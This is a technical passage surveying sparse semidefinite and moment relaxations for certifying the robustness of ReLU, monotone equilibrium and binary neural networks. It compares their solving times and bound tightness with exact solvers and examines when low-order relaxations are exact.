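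DeepSDP, the main method that Newton and Papachristodoulou compare with, is an SDP built from quadratic constraints. It can also use bounds on the slope between any two points of an activation function, which give one constraint for each pair of neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these constraints out. A network with 800 neurons has 319,600 pairs, and most of the constraints would link non-adjacent layers and destroy the sparsity.

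### A bound on the output

One can prove that a network's output vector $y$ satisfies $c^\top y \le \gamma$ by showing that the network's constraints have no solution with $c^\top y > \gamma$. The *Positivstellensatz*, which Stengle proved in 1974, states that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when there is an algebraic identity expressing $-1$ as a sum of terms that would all be nonnegative at a solution. Unlike Putinar's theorem, the Positivstellensatz needs no compactness condition, but its identities may include products of the inequalities.

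Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out those products. With $g_i$ for the inequalities and $h_j$ for the equations, they look for the smallest $\gamma$ such that

$$\gamma - c^\top y = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i + \sum_j \tau_j\, h_j,$$

where $\sigma_0$ and the $\sigma_i$ are sums of squares and the $\tau_j$ are arbitrary polynomials. This is the SOS certificate of the ordinary hierarchy. Constant multipliers correspond to the moment relaxation of order one, and multipliers of degree two to order two. Solving the problem for several directions $c$ gives a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, that contains every possible output.

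### Two adjacent layers in each clique

If every weight is nonzero, each clique consists of two adjacent layers, as in the order-one splitting of Batten and colleagues. Newton and Papachristodoulou also split an SDP this way in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification* (2021), and their later work uses the same cliques at a higher relaxation order.

With $n$ neurons in every layer, a clique has $2n$ variables, and its order-two moment matrix has side $(n+1)(2n+1)$:

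| Neurons per layer | Side at order two | Moments per clique |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 15 | 70 |
| 8 | 153 | 4,845 |
| 25 | 1,326 | 316,251 |
| 50 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 |
| 100 | 20,301 | 70,058,751 |

None of these numbers depends on depth, since another layer only adds another block of the same size. For a network with one input and 100 hidden layers of two neurons, the dense order-two matrix has side 20,503, while the largest sparse block has side 15. At width 100, however, a single copy of one block takes up 3.3 GB, even with only two hidden layers.

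The input also counts as a layer, so if 784 pixels feed a first hidden layer of 100 neurons, the first clique has 884 variables and its order-two matrix has side 392,055. The networks in the experiments have only one or two inputs. Newton and Papachristodoulou also use CS-TSSOS, which exploits missing monomials within each clique, so their blocks may be smaller than the table indicates.

### Solving times on narrow networks

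Newton and Papachristodoulou tested networks with random Gaussian weights on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, increasing the network size until the SDP took more than 1,000 seconds to solve.

On ReLU networks with two neurons per layer, the order-one sparse relaxation scaled better with depth than DeepSDP and the layer-wise SDP of Batten and colleagues. In the journal version, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) report that the order-two relaxation performed about as well as those two order-one methods. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN took about as long as the order-one sparse relaxation but ran into numerical problems beyond 400 layers.

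Newton and Papachristodoulou found in the preprint that the order-two relaxation no longer scaled well for ReLU at eight neurons per layer. For sigmoid and tanh, it scaled worse than their earlier dense method, NNPsatz, while the sparse order-one relaxation scaled much better than NNPsatz. This agrees with the block sizes, because going from two to eight neurons per layer multiplies the number of moments per clique by almost 70.

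They also fixed the depth at 100 layers and increased the width. For ReLU networks, NNPsatz exceeded the time limit with more than two neurons per layer. The sparse method handled wider networks than DeepSDP, the layer-wise SDP and α,β-CROWN. With sigmoid or tanh activations, α,β-CROWN needed more than 1,000 seconds even for a single neuron per layer.

These comparisons favour the sparse method because they use very deep networks with only a few neurons per layer, which Newton and Papachristodoulou acknowledge is the best case for layer-wise cliques. Practical image classifiers are much wider. Newton and Papachristodoulou justify their choice with a theoretical result that depth matters more than width for expressive power, and they leave tests on real networks to future work.

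### Accuracy and its price

The journal version compares the bounds on a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and five layers of eight neurons.

| Method | Time | Bounds on the outputs |
|---|---:|---|
| Sparse relaxation, order two | 688 s | close to the true range |
| Sparse relaxation, order one | 3.3 s | same as DeepSDP |
| DeepSDP | 3.9 s | looser than order two |
| Layer-wise SDP | 15.5 s | same as DeepSDP |

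The order-two relaxation removes most of the error but takes about 200 times as long as order one on a network with only 40 hidden neurons. On the same network, α,β-CROWN took 4.7 seconds, and DeepPoly, which propagates simple linear bounds, took 0.02 seconds. In the preprint, the order-two bounds were also close to the true range for a network with eight layers of eight neurons.

The published formulas cannot fully explain the order-one result. They describe the input box by linear inequalities, so with constant multipliers no term of the certificate contains the square of an input $x_i$. A sum of squares without $x_i^2$ cannot contain a product of $x_i$ with another variable, so the ReLU equations of the first layer must have multiplier zero. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. Since the bounds matched DeepSDP's, the program presumably described the box by quadratic inequalities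 instead.

The preprint reports tight bounds for a random sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, where interval arithmetic gave very loose bounds. But the network mapped the whole input set to almost a single point, so this was not a demanding test.

### Error that grows from layer to layer

Small blocks make a deep relaxation tractable but don't guarantee tight bounds. The tests with 100 layers measured only time, and the accuracy tests stopped at 12 layers. Boyer and colleagues observed that order-one bounds get looser with depth, and a small example shows how this can happen.

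In an example network, each layer has two neurons, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, and passes $p - q$ to the next layer as its $s$. Since $p - q = s$, every layer receives the network's input $x$ unchanged. The network outputs $p + q$ from the last layer, which equals $|x|$, so its maximum for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ is $1$ at any depth.

In the order-one relaxation with the ReLU constraints and $x^2 \le 1$, let $x$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and, in every layer but the last, set $p = s$ and $q = -s$. Both ReLU equations hold. The conditions $p \ge 0$ and $q \ge 0$ each fail half the time, but order one only requires them on average, and both averages are zero. The next layer then receives $p - q = 2s$. The error doubles with each layer, and the bound for $m$ hidden layers is $2^{m-1}$.

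Bounds on the activations stop this growth. Interval arithmetic shows that $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1 in every layer. Adding these bounds as linear constraints limits the result to 2. Writing them in the quadratic form $p^2 \le p$ and $q^2 \le q$ instead gives the exact value, 1, at every depth.

Order two is exact here without any activation bounds. Multiplying each neuron's ReLU equation by the other neuron and adding the results gives

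$$L_y(p^2q) + L_y(pq^2) = 0.$$

Neither moment can be negative, because $q \ge 0$ multiplied by $p^2$ and $p \ge 0$ multiplied by $q^2$ are both order-two conditions. Hence both are zero. The condition $L_y\bigl(p(q-r)^2\bigr) \ge 0$ now reads $r^2 L_y(p) \ge 2r\,L_y(pq)$ for every number $r$, positive or negative, which forces $L_y(pq) = 0$. It follows that

$$L_y\bigl((p-q)^2\bigr) = L_y(p^2) + L_y(q^2) = L_y\bigl(s(p-q)\bigr),$$

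and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second moment of $p - q$ is at most that of $s$. Nothing can grow from one layer to the next. Every monomial in this argument belongs to two adjacent layers, so the sparse relaxation is enough.

### Networks defined by an equation

An *equilibrium network* has a single hidden state $z$, which solves

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + Ux + b),$$

and its scores are $Cz + c$. One can think of it as a network that applies the same layer over and over, with the input $x$ fed in each time, until the state stops changing. For example, take one neuron with $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 z + x)$ and $x = 1$. Starting from zero, the repeated layers give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and approach the solution $z = 2$.

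For some weights the equation does not define a network at all. With $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z + x)$, there are two solutions at $x = -1$, namely 0 and 1, and none at $x = 1$. *Monotone* equilibrium networks avoid this by a restriction on the weights. For some $\mu > 0$,

$$v^\top (I - W)\, v \ \ge\ \mu\, \|v\|^2 \quad \text{for every vector } v,$$

which guarantees exactly one solution for every input. For a single neuron, it means that the weight on $z$ is less than 1.

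Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, describe the hidden state with the usual ReLU constraints:

$$z(z - Wz - Ux - b) = 0, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge Wz + Ux + b.$$

Every solution of this system is the network's actual state, so the description is exact. It contains no layers or iteration and has one variable for each input and each neuron.

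This removes the extra computation that depth requires, but it also leaves no chain of layers to split. If $W$ has no zeros, all inputs and neurons belong to one clique. The digit network in the experiments has 784 inputs and 87 neurons, so its order-one moment matrix has side 872. At order two the side would be 380,628. Chen and colleagues use order one throughout.

The restriction on $W$ also keeps the order-one relaxation from becoming arbitrarily loose. Adding up the ReLU equations gives $L_y(z^\top(I-W)z) = L_y(z^\top(Ux+b))$. The left side is at least $\mu\,L_y(\|z\|^2)$, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the right side yields

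$$\sqrt{L_y(\|z\|^2)} \ \le\ \frac1\mu \sqrt{L_y(\|Ux+b\|^2)}.$$

The relaxed state therefore has a limited size even without interval bounds. This guarantee does not apply to the two-neuron layers in the previous example, because stacking all their activations into one vector $z$ gives a $W$ that violates the monotonicity condition once there are two or more layers.

### Three ways to certify an equilibrium network

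The *robustness model* is the margin problem with the constraints on $z$ in place of the layer-by-layer ones.

The *Lipschitz model* needs the derivative of a state that the network defines only through an equation. With $s$ for the vector of ReLU slopes, differentiating the equation shows that the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $z$ satisfies

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(s)(WJ + U).$$

For the digit network, $J$ has 68,208 entries, too many to use as SDP variables. But the objective contains $J$ only through the product $J^\top C^\top v$, where $v$ weights the scores. Chen and colleagues compute this product directly with two vectors of 87 entries each:

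$$r = W^\top y + C^\top v, \qquad y = \mathrm{diag}(s)\, r, \qquad J^\top C^\top v = U^\top y.$$

The problem is then to maximise $t^\top U^\top y$, where $t$ is again a direction in input space. The constraints are quadratic for the two norms used in the experiments, so the problem still has degree two. Its order-one moment matrix is 1,937 × 1,937.

(In the published problem, nothing limits the size of $v$. The constraints are $w^\top v \le 1$ and $\|w\| \le 1$ with $w$ as a further unknown, and $w = 0$ satisfies both for any $v$. The correct condition is that the dual norm of $v$ is at most 1, and the finite results suggest that the program contained some such limit.)

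With the resulting constant $L$, each score changes by at most $\varepsilon L$. The true class can lose that much while a wrong class gains as much, so an image is certified if its true class leads by more than $2\varepsilon L$.

The *ellipsoid model* encloses all possible score vectors in an ellipsoid $\{\xi : \|Q\xi + q\| \le 1\}$ and makes its volume as small as possible. The certificate that the ellipsoid contains every output is

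$$1 - \|Q(Cz + c) + q\|^2 = \sigma_0 + \text{multiples of the constraints on } x \text{ and } z,$$

where $\sigma_0$ is a sum of squares of linear polynomials and all other multipliers are numbers. A simple formula then gives the largest score difference on the ellipsoid for each wrong class, so one SDP covers all nine. Its matrix has side 872, as in the robustness model.

Apart from solver errors, the robustness model certifies every image that the ellipsoid certifies. Any linear bound on an ellipsoid can be written as a positive multiple of $1 - \|Q\xi + q\|^2$ plus a sum of squares. Substituting the ellipsoid's certificate into this identity gives an order-one certificate for the robustness model with the same bound. However, the ellipsoid also provides a single description of the reachable scores, which is useful for questions other than classification.

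### Results on digits

The network had 87 neurons and $\mu = 20$, and the solver ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used the Lipschitz bound from *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021), which requires no optimisation. It states that

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{\|U\|}{\mu}\, \|x - x'\|$$

in the Euclidean norm. To bound the scores instead of the state, one multiplies by the norm of $C$, and converting from Euclidean to per-pixel distance costs a further factor of 28.

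The entries are percentages of the first 100 MNIST test images.

| Allowed change | Robustness | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz | Earlier Lipschitz bound | Withstood PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Euclidean, 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 91 | 99 |
| Per pixel, 0.01 | 99 | 92 | 24 | 0 | 99 |
| Per pixel, 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Per pixel, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The robustness model took about 150 seconds per wrong class, or 1,350 seconds per image. The ellipsoid model took about 500 seconds per image. The Lipschitz model took about half an hour for each norm, after which it could check any number of images.

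The SDP lowered the Lipschitz constant only slightly for Euclidean distance, from 4.80 to 4.67, but much more for per-pixel distance, from 824.14 to 108.84. Even with the lower constant, certifying an image at a per-pixel radius of 0.01 requires a lead of about 7.1, compared with 53.5 for the earlier constant. Both leads account for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network.

At a radius of 0.05, the robustness model certified 24 images, while 82 withstood the PGD attack. Some of the other 58 may have counterexamples that PGD missed, but the gap suggests that the order-one relaxation is often too loose at this radius, even though the description of the network is exact.

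Chen and colleagues conclude that equilibrium networks are much less robust to per-pixel changes than to Euclidean ones. They contrast this with ordinary networks, which earlier work had certified on MNIST at a per-pixel radius of 0.1. But the two norms are hard to compare at equal radii. A box of radius 0.1 around a digit has corners at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from its centre, so it allows far larger changes than a Euclidean ball of the same radius. Those ordinary networks had also been trained for robustness, while the equilibrium network apparently had not.

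Larger inputs are a problem for all three models. According to Chen and colleagues, the solver, MOSEK, can handle matrices up to about 5,000 by 5,000. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so the robustness model can include fewer than 2,000 neurons, and the Lipschitz model already exceeds the limit. The memory-saving method of Dathathri and colleagues does not carry over directly, because each gradient step would involve solving a fixed-point equation.

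In *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Müller, Staab and colleagues (2021) instead applied the fixed-point iteration to whole sets of states, using a convex relaxation to check efficiently whether one set contains another. They describe earlier methods as either imprecise or severely limited in scalability, and Chen's web page for the 2021 paper now lists their verifier as the state of the art.

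## Binary networks

In a *binary network*, every hidden activation is $-1$ or $1$ and every weight is $-1$, $0$ or $1$, where a zero weight means a missing connection. Such networks need little memory and replace most multiplications with bit operations, so they suit small devices such as delivery drones. In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) present what is, to their knowledge, the first SDP-based verifier for these networks. The margin problem is a QCQP at any depth, as it is for ReLU. Its plain first-order relaxation is hardly better than a linear program, so Yang and colleagues add constraints to tighten it.

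### Encoding the sign function

A hidden neuron computes $y = \mathrm{sign}(s + b)$, where $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$ is the weighted sum of its inputs and $b$ is its bias. Two polynomial conditions describe it:

$$y^2 = 1, \qquad y\,(s + b) \ge 0.$$

If $s + b$ is positive, $y$ must be $1$, and if it is negative, $y$ must be $-1$. At zero, both values satisfy the conditions, whichever one the network outputs. This is unavoidable with continuous inputs, because equations and non-strict inequalities describe a closed set, and a closed set that contains the points just below zero with $y = -1$ also contains their limit at zero.

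Certificates remain valid because the extra points can only make the bound more pessimistic. For example, if $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 1$, then $\mathrm{sign}(x) + \mathrm{sign}(-x)$ is never negative, but the encoding allows $-2$ at $x = 0$. Ties are rare after the first hidden layer because $s$ is an integer and can cancel the bias only if the bias is also an integer. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, avoid ties by restricting pixels to multiples of $1/255$. The sum then takes only discrete values, so a linear inequality can separate zero from the nearest negative value.

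### One neuron in the plain relaxation

Take a neuron that outputs the majority of three inputs, each $-1$ or $1$, so that $y = \mathrm{sign}(s)$ with $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The linear relaxation encloses it between two lines,

$$\tfrac23 s - 1 \ \le\ y \ \le\ \tfrac23 s + 1.$$

Shor's relaxation does not imply the lower line. Let all three inputs be $1$, so that the true output is $1$, and let $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then $y$ and $ys$ both average $0$. This satisfies the sign condition but violates the lower line, which requires $y$ to average at least $1$.

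Yang and colleagues use moments of this kind to prove that, for every binary network with at least two hidden layers, there is a linear objective for which the LP bound is tighter than the first-order SDP bound.

### Constraints that are redundant only in the original problem

The first repair splits the sign condition in two:

$$(y + 1)(s + b) \ge 0, \qquad (y - 1)(s + b) \ge 0.$$

When $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, one of these two conditions is trivial and the other is the old condition. In the relaxation, the two together are stronger than the old condition, because it is their average. With $u = (y+1)/2$, they become the two inequalities that follow from the second-order pair matrices in HR-2.

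The split excludes the coin toss, for which $(y-1)s$ averages $-3$, but it still leaves a gap. Suppose the three inputs always agree, with common value $\sigma$, and let $\sigma$ average $\tfrac12$, $y$ average $-\tfrac12$ and $y\sigma$ average $\tfrac12$. The moment matrix is positive semidefinite and both split conditions hold, but these moments violate the lower line, which requires $y$ to average at least $0$. No real distribution has these moments, because the event $y = 1$, $\sigma = -1$ would have probability $-\tfrac18$.

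To exclude such cases, Yang and colleagues add two constraints that they call *tautologies*. If the neuron has $n$ nonzero weights, then $s$ lies between $-n$ and $n$, so

$$(y + 1)(n - s) \ge 0, \qquad (1 - y)(n + s) \ge 0.$$

In the original problem these are products of nonnegative factors and exclude nothing. In the example, however, $(y+1)(3-s)$ averages $-\tfrac32$. Adding the first tautology to the second split condition gives

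$$(y - 1)s + (y + 1)(3 - s) = 3y + 3 - 2s \ \ge\ 0,$$

which is exactly the lower line. The unknown product $ys$ has cancelled. The other two constraints give the upper line in the same way. For a linear objective on a box, the tightened relaxation is therefore at least as good as both the LP and the plain first-order relaxation.

### Staying at order one

Order two would supply the tautologies automatically. Since $y^2 = 1$ and $x_j^2 = 1$, each product in

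$$(y+1)(n-s) = \sum_{w_j \ne 0} (1+y)(1 - w_jx_j)$$

equals a quarter of its own square, and order two includes all squares of quadratics. But order two is too large for a digit classifier, because the sign condition of each first-layer neuron joins all the pixels in one clique, as the slope condition does in the Lipschitz problem. The tautologies add the useful part of this information to the first-order program as two linear constraints per neuron.

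At order one, the cliques depend only on which variables are multiplied together. The sign conditions multiply a neuron by its inputs but never multiply two pixels. With two hidden layers, it is enough to join all the neurons of the first hidden layer to each other. Each clique then consists of this layer and either one pixel or one neuron of the second layer. In deeper networks, the intermediate cliques each consist of two adjacent hidden layers.

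For a network with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, this gives 1,284 cliques with 502 × 502 matrices, while a layer-wise split that keeps the pixels together has a 1,285 × 1,285 block. The clique size no longer depends on the number of pixels. However, the cliques overlap almost completely, so their matrices together have about a hundred times as many entries as the single dense matrix, unless zero weights or neurons with a fixed sign make the cliques smaller.

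Yang and colleagues also mention cliques of one neuron and one of its inputs, which are faster but give much looser bounds. They state that these pairs have the running intersection property, but two neurons that share two inputs form a cycle that violates it.

### How much the extra constraints help

On random networks, the plain first-order relaxation was about as loose as the LP. The table shows lower bounds, so higher values are better. The times are for the tightened relaxation.

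| Inputs and hidden layers | Inputs per neuron | LP | Plain order one | Tightened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500–100–100 | all | −77.89 | −78.58 | −27.17; 795 s |
| 500, then five layers of 100 | all | −78.12 | −78.10 | −16.04; 1,255 s |
| 500–100–100 | 10 | −98.16 | −94.59 | −80.84; 13 s |
| 3,000–1,000–1,000 | 2 | −999.83 | −989.65 | −943.68; 82 s |

The tightened program took about as long as the plain one. It gained most on densely connected networks.

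### Digits under the maximum norm

The main tests used two MNIST networks, A and B, each with two hidden layers of 500 neurons and over 95% accuracy. About 34% of the weights in A and 19% in B are zero. Yang and colleagues minimised the true class's lead, so a positive lower bound certifies the classification. For comparison, they ran the commercial solver Gurobi for up to 600 seconds on an exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that searches for a counterexample.

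The table covers the first 100 test images. A radius of 1 is one grey level out of 255, and times are averages per image.

| Network | Radius | Certified by LP | Certified by SDP | Certified by MILP | Counterexamples from MILP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.25 | 83 | 91; 3.6 s | 95; 0.04 s | 3 |
| A | 0.5 | 31 | 60; 6.7 s | 94; 1.2 s | 4 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 21; 10.8 s | 50; 252 s | 15 |
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 6; 38 s | 12; 428 s | 20 |
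| B | 0.25 | 14 | 59; 12 s | 95; 2.2 s | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 23; 42 s | 63; 221 s | 9 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 9; 139 s | 19; 456 s | 10 |

The SDP is far better than the LP, but the exact solver certified more images in every row and also found counterexamples, which a relaxation cannot do. The exact solver was also faster at small radii, but it often ran out of time at larger ones, leaving 68 images undecided on network A at radius 1.5.

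Average times overstate the SDP's speed, because they include images on which it finished quickly without a verdict. The SDP certified six images at radius 1.5. The exact solver was faster on four of them, took 519 seconds on the fifth, compared with 18 for the SDP, and timed out on the sixth, which the SDP certified in 71 seconds. At radius 1.75 the SDP certified two images, and the exact solver timed out on both.

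All these radii are much smaller than the 0.1 used in the ReLU experiments, which corresponds to 25.5 grey levels, 17 times the largest radius in the table. Below radius 1, the box contains no image with whole-number grey levels other than the original, so those rows matter only if the input is continuous.

The trained networks are larger than most of the random ones, yet their SDPs took much less time to solve. This is probably because most first-layer neurons keep the same sign throughout such a small box and drop out of the problem, which would also explain why the solving time grows with the radius.

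### Euclidean balls and colour images

A Euclidean ball adds one quadratic constraint. This changes little for the SDP, but it turns the exact problem into a mixed-integer nonlinear program. The radii below are multiplied by 255, with pixels scaled between $-1$ and $1$.

| Network | Radius × 255 | Certified by SDP | Certified by exact solver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 70; 5.2 s | 93; 33 s |
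| A | 20 | 36; 20 s | 30; 447 s |
| A | 30 | 13; 34 s | 6; 556 s |
| B | 5 | 81; 8.6 s | 96; 3.3 s |
| B | 10 | 46; 19 s | 58; 273 s |
| B | 15 | 27; 63 s | 23; 476 s |

The SDP, an incomplete method, certified more images than the complete, exact solver in three of the six settings because the exact solver was limited by time. On network A at radius 20, the exact solver timed out on nine of the 36 images that the SDP certified.

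Yang and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons, at a radius of 0.2/255 and with a one-hour time limit. The network's accuracy was 47.66%, and it classified 22 of the first 40 test images correctly. The SDP certified four of these, in 6 to 20 minutes each. The exact solver certified one of the four, in nine seconds, and timed out on the other three. It also found counterexamples for 12 images, most of them within two seconds. Neither method decided the remaining six. The two methods therefore complement each other, and Yang and colleagues propose using their SDP instead of the LP for the bounds inside an exact solver.

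### Rounding errors near the jump

The sign function can turn a tiny rounding error into a wrong result. If a solver computes a neuron's input as $-1.95 \cdot 10^{-14}$, the true value may be positive, in which case the output should be $1$ instead of $-1$. This changes the weighted sum of every connected neuron in the next layer by 2. A mixed-integer solver fixes signs throughout its search, so such an error can make it accept an impossible pattern of signs or reject a possible one. Yang and colleagues therefore give the exact solver a margin of $10^{-7}$ for deciding a sign, and all the exact results above use this version.

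Solving the SDP does not require determining any signs. Its certificate is a polynomial identity, and rounding leaves a small error in the coefficients. Because all variables are bounded, interval arithmetic can bound the effect of this error, and subtracting that amount from the computed value gives a rigorous lower bound. The reported times cover only the SDP solver, not this correction. Among the individual results that Yang and colleagues list for digits, the smallest positive bound is 0.14, so a correction of ordinary size should not change any of those verdicts.

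Even a rigorous bound applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. On a real device, rounding can flip the sign of a first-layer weighted sum that is close to zero. Later layers add no rounding error because their weighted sums are integers, which a computer adds exactly.

The problem disappears with Boolean inputs. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues present a solver for Boolean formulas that handles binary neurons directly and writes a proof for a separate, formally verified checker. On a robustness benchmark, the solver produced checked proofs for 99% of the queries that have no counterexample. The proof checks also revealed a bug in the solver during development. However, the only input changes the method considers are bit flips, so it does not cover the continuous boxes and balls of the SDP.

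### Better linear bounds for exact solvers

Kim and Luedtke improved the linear bounds of the exact approach instead of replacing them with an SDP. Working forwards from the input, they solved small integer programs to find neurons whose output is fixed and pairs of neurons that cannot produce a particular combination of outputs. They added these facts to the main integer program as linear constraints. They also combined all the wrong classes in one problem, as Boyer and colleagues did for ReLU.

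They tested nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers, mostly with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. On the largest network, the new constraints reduced the gap between the LP bound and the best solution found from 180% to 14% of the largest conceivable margin. Over 445 instances, the average solving time fell from 212 to 25 seconds, and the average search tree shrank from about 9,200 nodes to 7. Fixing neurons alone cut the time to 41 seconds, which accounts for most of the speed-up. The constraints on pairs helped more on the deeper networks, and on the largest one they cut the time from 276 to 68 seconds. Adding known inequalities for single neurons made the solver slightly slower.

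On a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, Kim and Luedtke certified ten images up to an average radius of 0.032 in the maximum norm, or about eight grey levels, allowing an hour per attempt. This radius is much larger than those in the SDP experiments, but the network is smaller and the inputs are restricted to whole grey levels. They report no comparison with an SDP, so it is unclear whether semidefinite bounds would still speed up an exact solver that already has these constraints.

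## When a low-order relaxation is exact or provably close

The moment bounds converge as the order grows, but in practice a verifier has to stop at order one or two. Few theorems cover these orders, and nearly all concern networks with one hidden layer. Even for these networks, no fixed order can be exact in every case unless P = NP, because verification is NP-hard and the SDP at a fixed order can be solved in polynomial time. Exactness therefore requires conditions on the weights, the input set or the objective.

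### A single neuron and a hyperbola

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, analysed the order-one relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues on a variant of the attack problem. Given an input $\hat x$ and a target $\hat z$ for the last hidden layer, the task is to find the nearest input whose activations $f(x)$ come within $\rho$ of the target:

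$$\min\ \|x - \hat x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x) - \hat z\| \le \rho.$$

The usual attack problem is to find activations in the half-space where the wrong class wins. A half-space is the limit of growing balls, so it corresponds to $\rho \to \infty$ with the target moving away at the same rate.

In the geometric picture from the 2018 paper, each variable is a vector whose projection on the unit vector $\vec e$ gives its value. For one neuron with $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the relaxation is exact when the optimal $\vec x$ and $\vec z$ lie on the line through $\vec e$. Zhang solves it in two steps. With $\vec x$ fixed, the ReLU constraints confine $\vec z$ to a cap of the sphere with diameter $\vec x$. The distance from $\hat z\vec e$ to this cap is

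$$\max\bigl\{\max(0, \vec e\cdot\vec x) - \hat z,\ \ \|\hat z\vec e - \tfrac12\vec x\| - \|\tfrac12\vec x\|\bigr\}.$$

The second step looks for the $\vec x$ closest to $\hat x\vec e$ that keeps this distance at or below $\rho$. The second expression compares the distances from $\vec x$ to two fixed points, $2\hat z\vec e$ and the origin, so its boundary is a hyperbola. If $\hat x\vec e$ is close to the curve, the nearest point is the vertex, which lies on the axis, and the relaxation is exact. From further away, the nearest point is on the side of the curve, and the relaxation is loose. The exact condition is

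$$\rho \ge |\hat z| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho < \frac{\hat z}{1 - \min\{0,\ \hat x/\hat z\}}.$$

For $\hat z = 1$ and $\hat x = -3$, the relaxation is loose for $\rho$ between $\tfrac14$ and 1. At $\rho = \tfrac12$, the nearest real solution is $x = \tfrac12$, at distance 3.5. With $\vec e = (1, 0)$, the relaxation also allows $\vec x = (0, 1.5)$ and $\vec z = (0.6, 0.3)$, at distance 3.35.

For a whole layer, Zhang proves exactness if $\rho$ is small compared with the smallest entry of $\hat z$ and the pre-activations at $\hat x$ are not too far from $\hat z$. The thresholds depend on how well conditioned the weight matrix is. But the exact problem is also easy in this case, because when $\rho$ is smaller than every entry of $\hat z$, every neuron must be active, each ReLU acts as the identity, and finding the nearest input is a convex problem.

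### What a second layer changes

Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ has the same nearest solution as the single neuron. In its relaxation, however, the first neuron's vector only has to lie in the region bounded by the hyperbola, instead of in a convex ball around the target. Zhang uses this difference to explain why the relaxation is usually loose for networks with several layers.

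The difference can be large. With $\hat z = 1$ and $\hat x = -3$ again, and $\rho = 0.2$, the true distance is 3.8. The relaxation of the single neuron gives this value, but the relaxation with the redundant second ReLU gives only 2.79.

Zhang's experiments started from one MNIST image and targeted the activations of another. On a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in all cases with one layer and in none with two or more. The result for deeper networks is slightly less certain because it comes from a local solver that could miss an exact solution, although Zhang found the solver reliable whenever the relaxation was tight.

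Zhang also approximated the usual attack problem on a network with one layer of 50 neurons, using balls of increasing radius. The relaxation was exact for $\rho$ from 0.07 to 0.4 and from 60 upwards, and loose in between. Even where it was loose, the network misclassified the input read off from the SDP solution, so the solution still gave a valid attack.

### Three cases with a linear objective

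In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study the margin problem itself for one hidden layer. They treat DeepSDP as the dual of the order-one relaxation and state that it is exact in three cases.

The first is a single neuron with one input, whose pre-activation $s$ ranges over an interval $[l, u]$. The relaxation is exact if the centre of the interval is not negative. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The sphere argument for the 2018 SDP bounds the output by

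$$\tfrac12\bigl(s + \sqrt{(l+u)s - lu}\bigr),$$

and for $u > 0$ this has its maximum at $s = u$, the correct place, as long as $-l \le 3u$. Beyond that the relaxation is loose. On the interval $[-5, 1]$ it gives $\tfrac98$, at $s = \tfrac14$, although the true maximum is 1.

In the second case, the input set is a ball and the layer may have any number of neurons. Azuma and colleagues state this result without a condition on the centre, but it does not hold for every centre. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the neuron on $[-5, 1]$ is a counterexample.

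With several neurons, the relaxation can be loose even when every interval is centred at zero. For example, if the input ranges over the unit disc and three neurons without biases have unit weight vectors 120° apart, the true maximum of the sum of their outputs is 1. The relaxation allows the input to have mean zero and a second moment of $\tfrac12$ in every direction, so each neuron can output 0.354, for a total of 1.06. The published proof writes the input vectors as combinations of the neuron vectors, then projects the neuron vectors onto $\vec e$ while keeping the coefficients fixed. This step is invalid because the coefficients depend on the neuron vectors.

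The third case is a box with a diagonal weight matrix. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into separate single-neuron problems. The bound for the layer is exact if the bound for each neuron is exact.

### Order two and the lone neuron

At order two, a single neuron with one input needs no condition on its interval. For $l < 0 < u$, let $y$ be the output and set

$$a = \frac{y}{u}, \qquad b = \frac{y - s}{-l}.$$

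Both are nonnegative, and $ab = 0$ by the ReLU equation. Multiplying $u - s \ge 0$ by $y^2$ and replacing $y^2s$ by $y^3$ gives $a^2(1-a) \ge 0$. Together with $a(1-a)^2 \ge 0$ this proves $a \ge a^2$, because

$$a - a^2 = a(1-a)^2 + a^2(1-a).$$

The same argument gives $b \ge b^2$. Finally,

$$1 - a - b = (1-a-b)^2 + (a - a^2) + (b - b^2) - 2ab,$$

so $a + b \le 1$. This is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, which order one misses. Order two therefore describes the neuron as tightly as any convex relaxation can.

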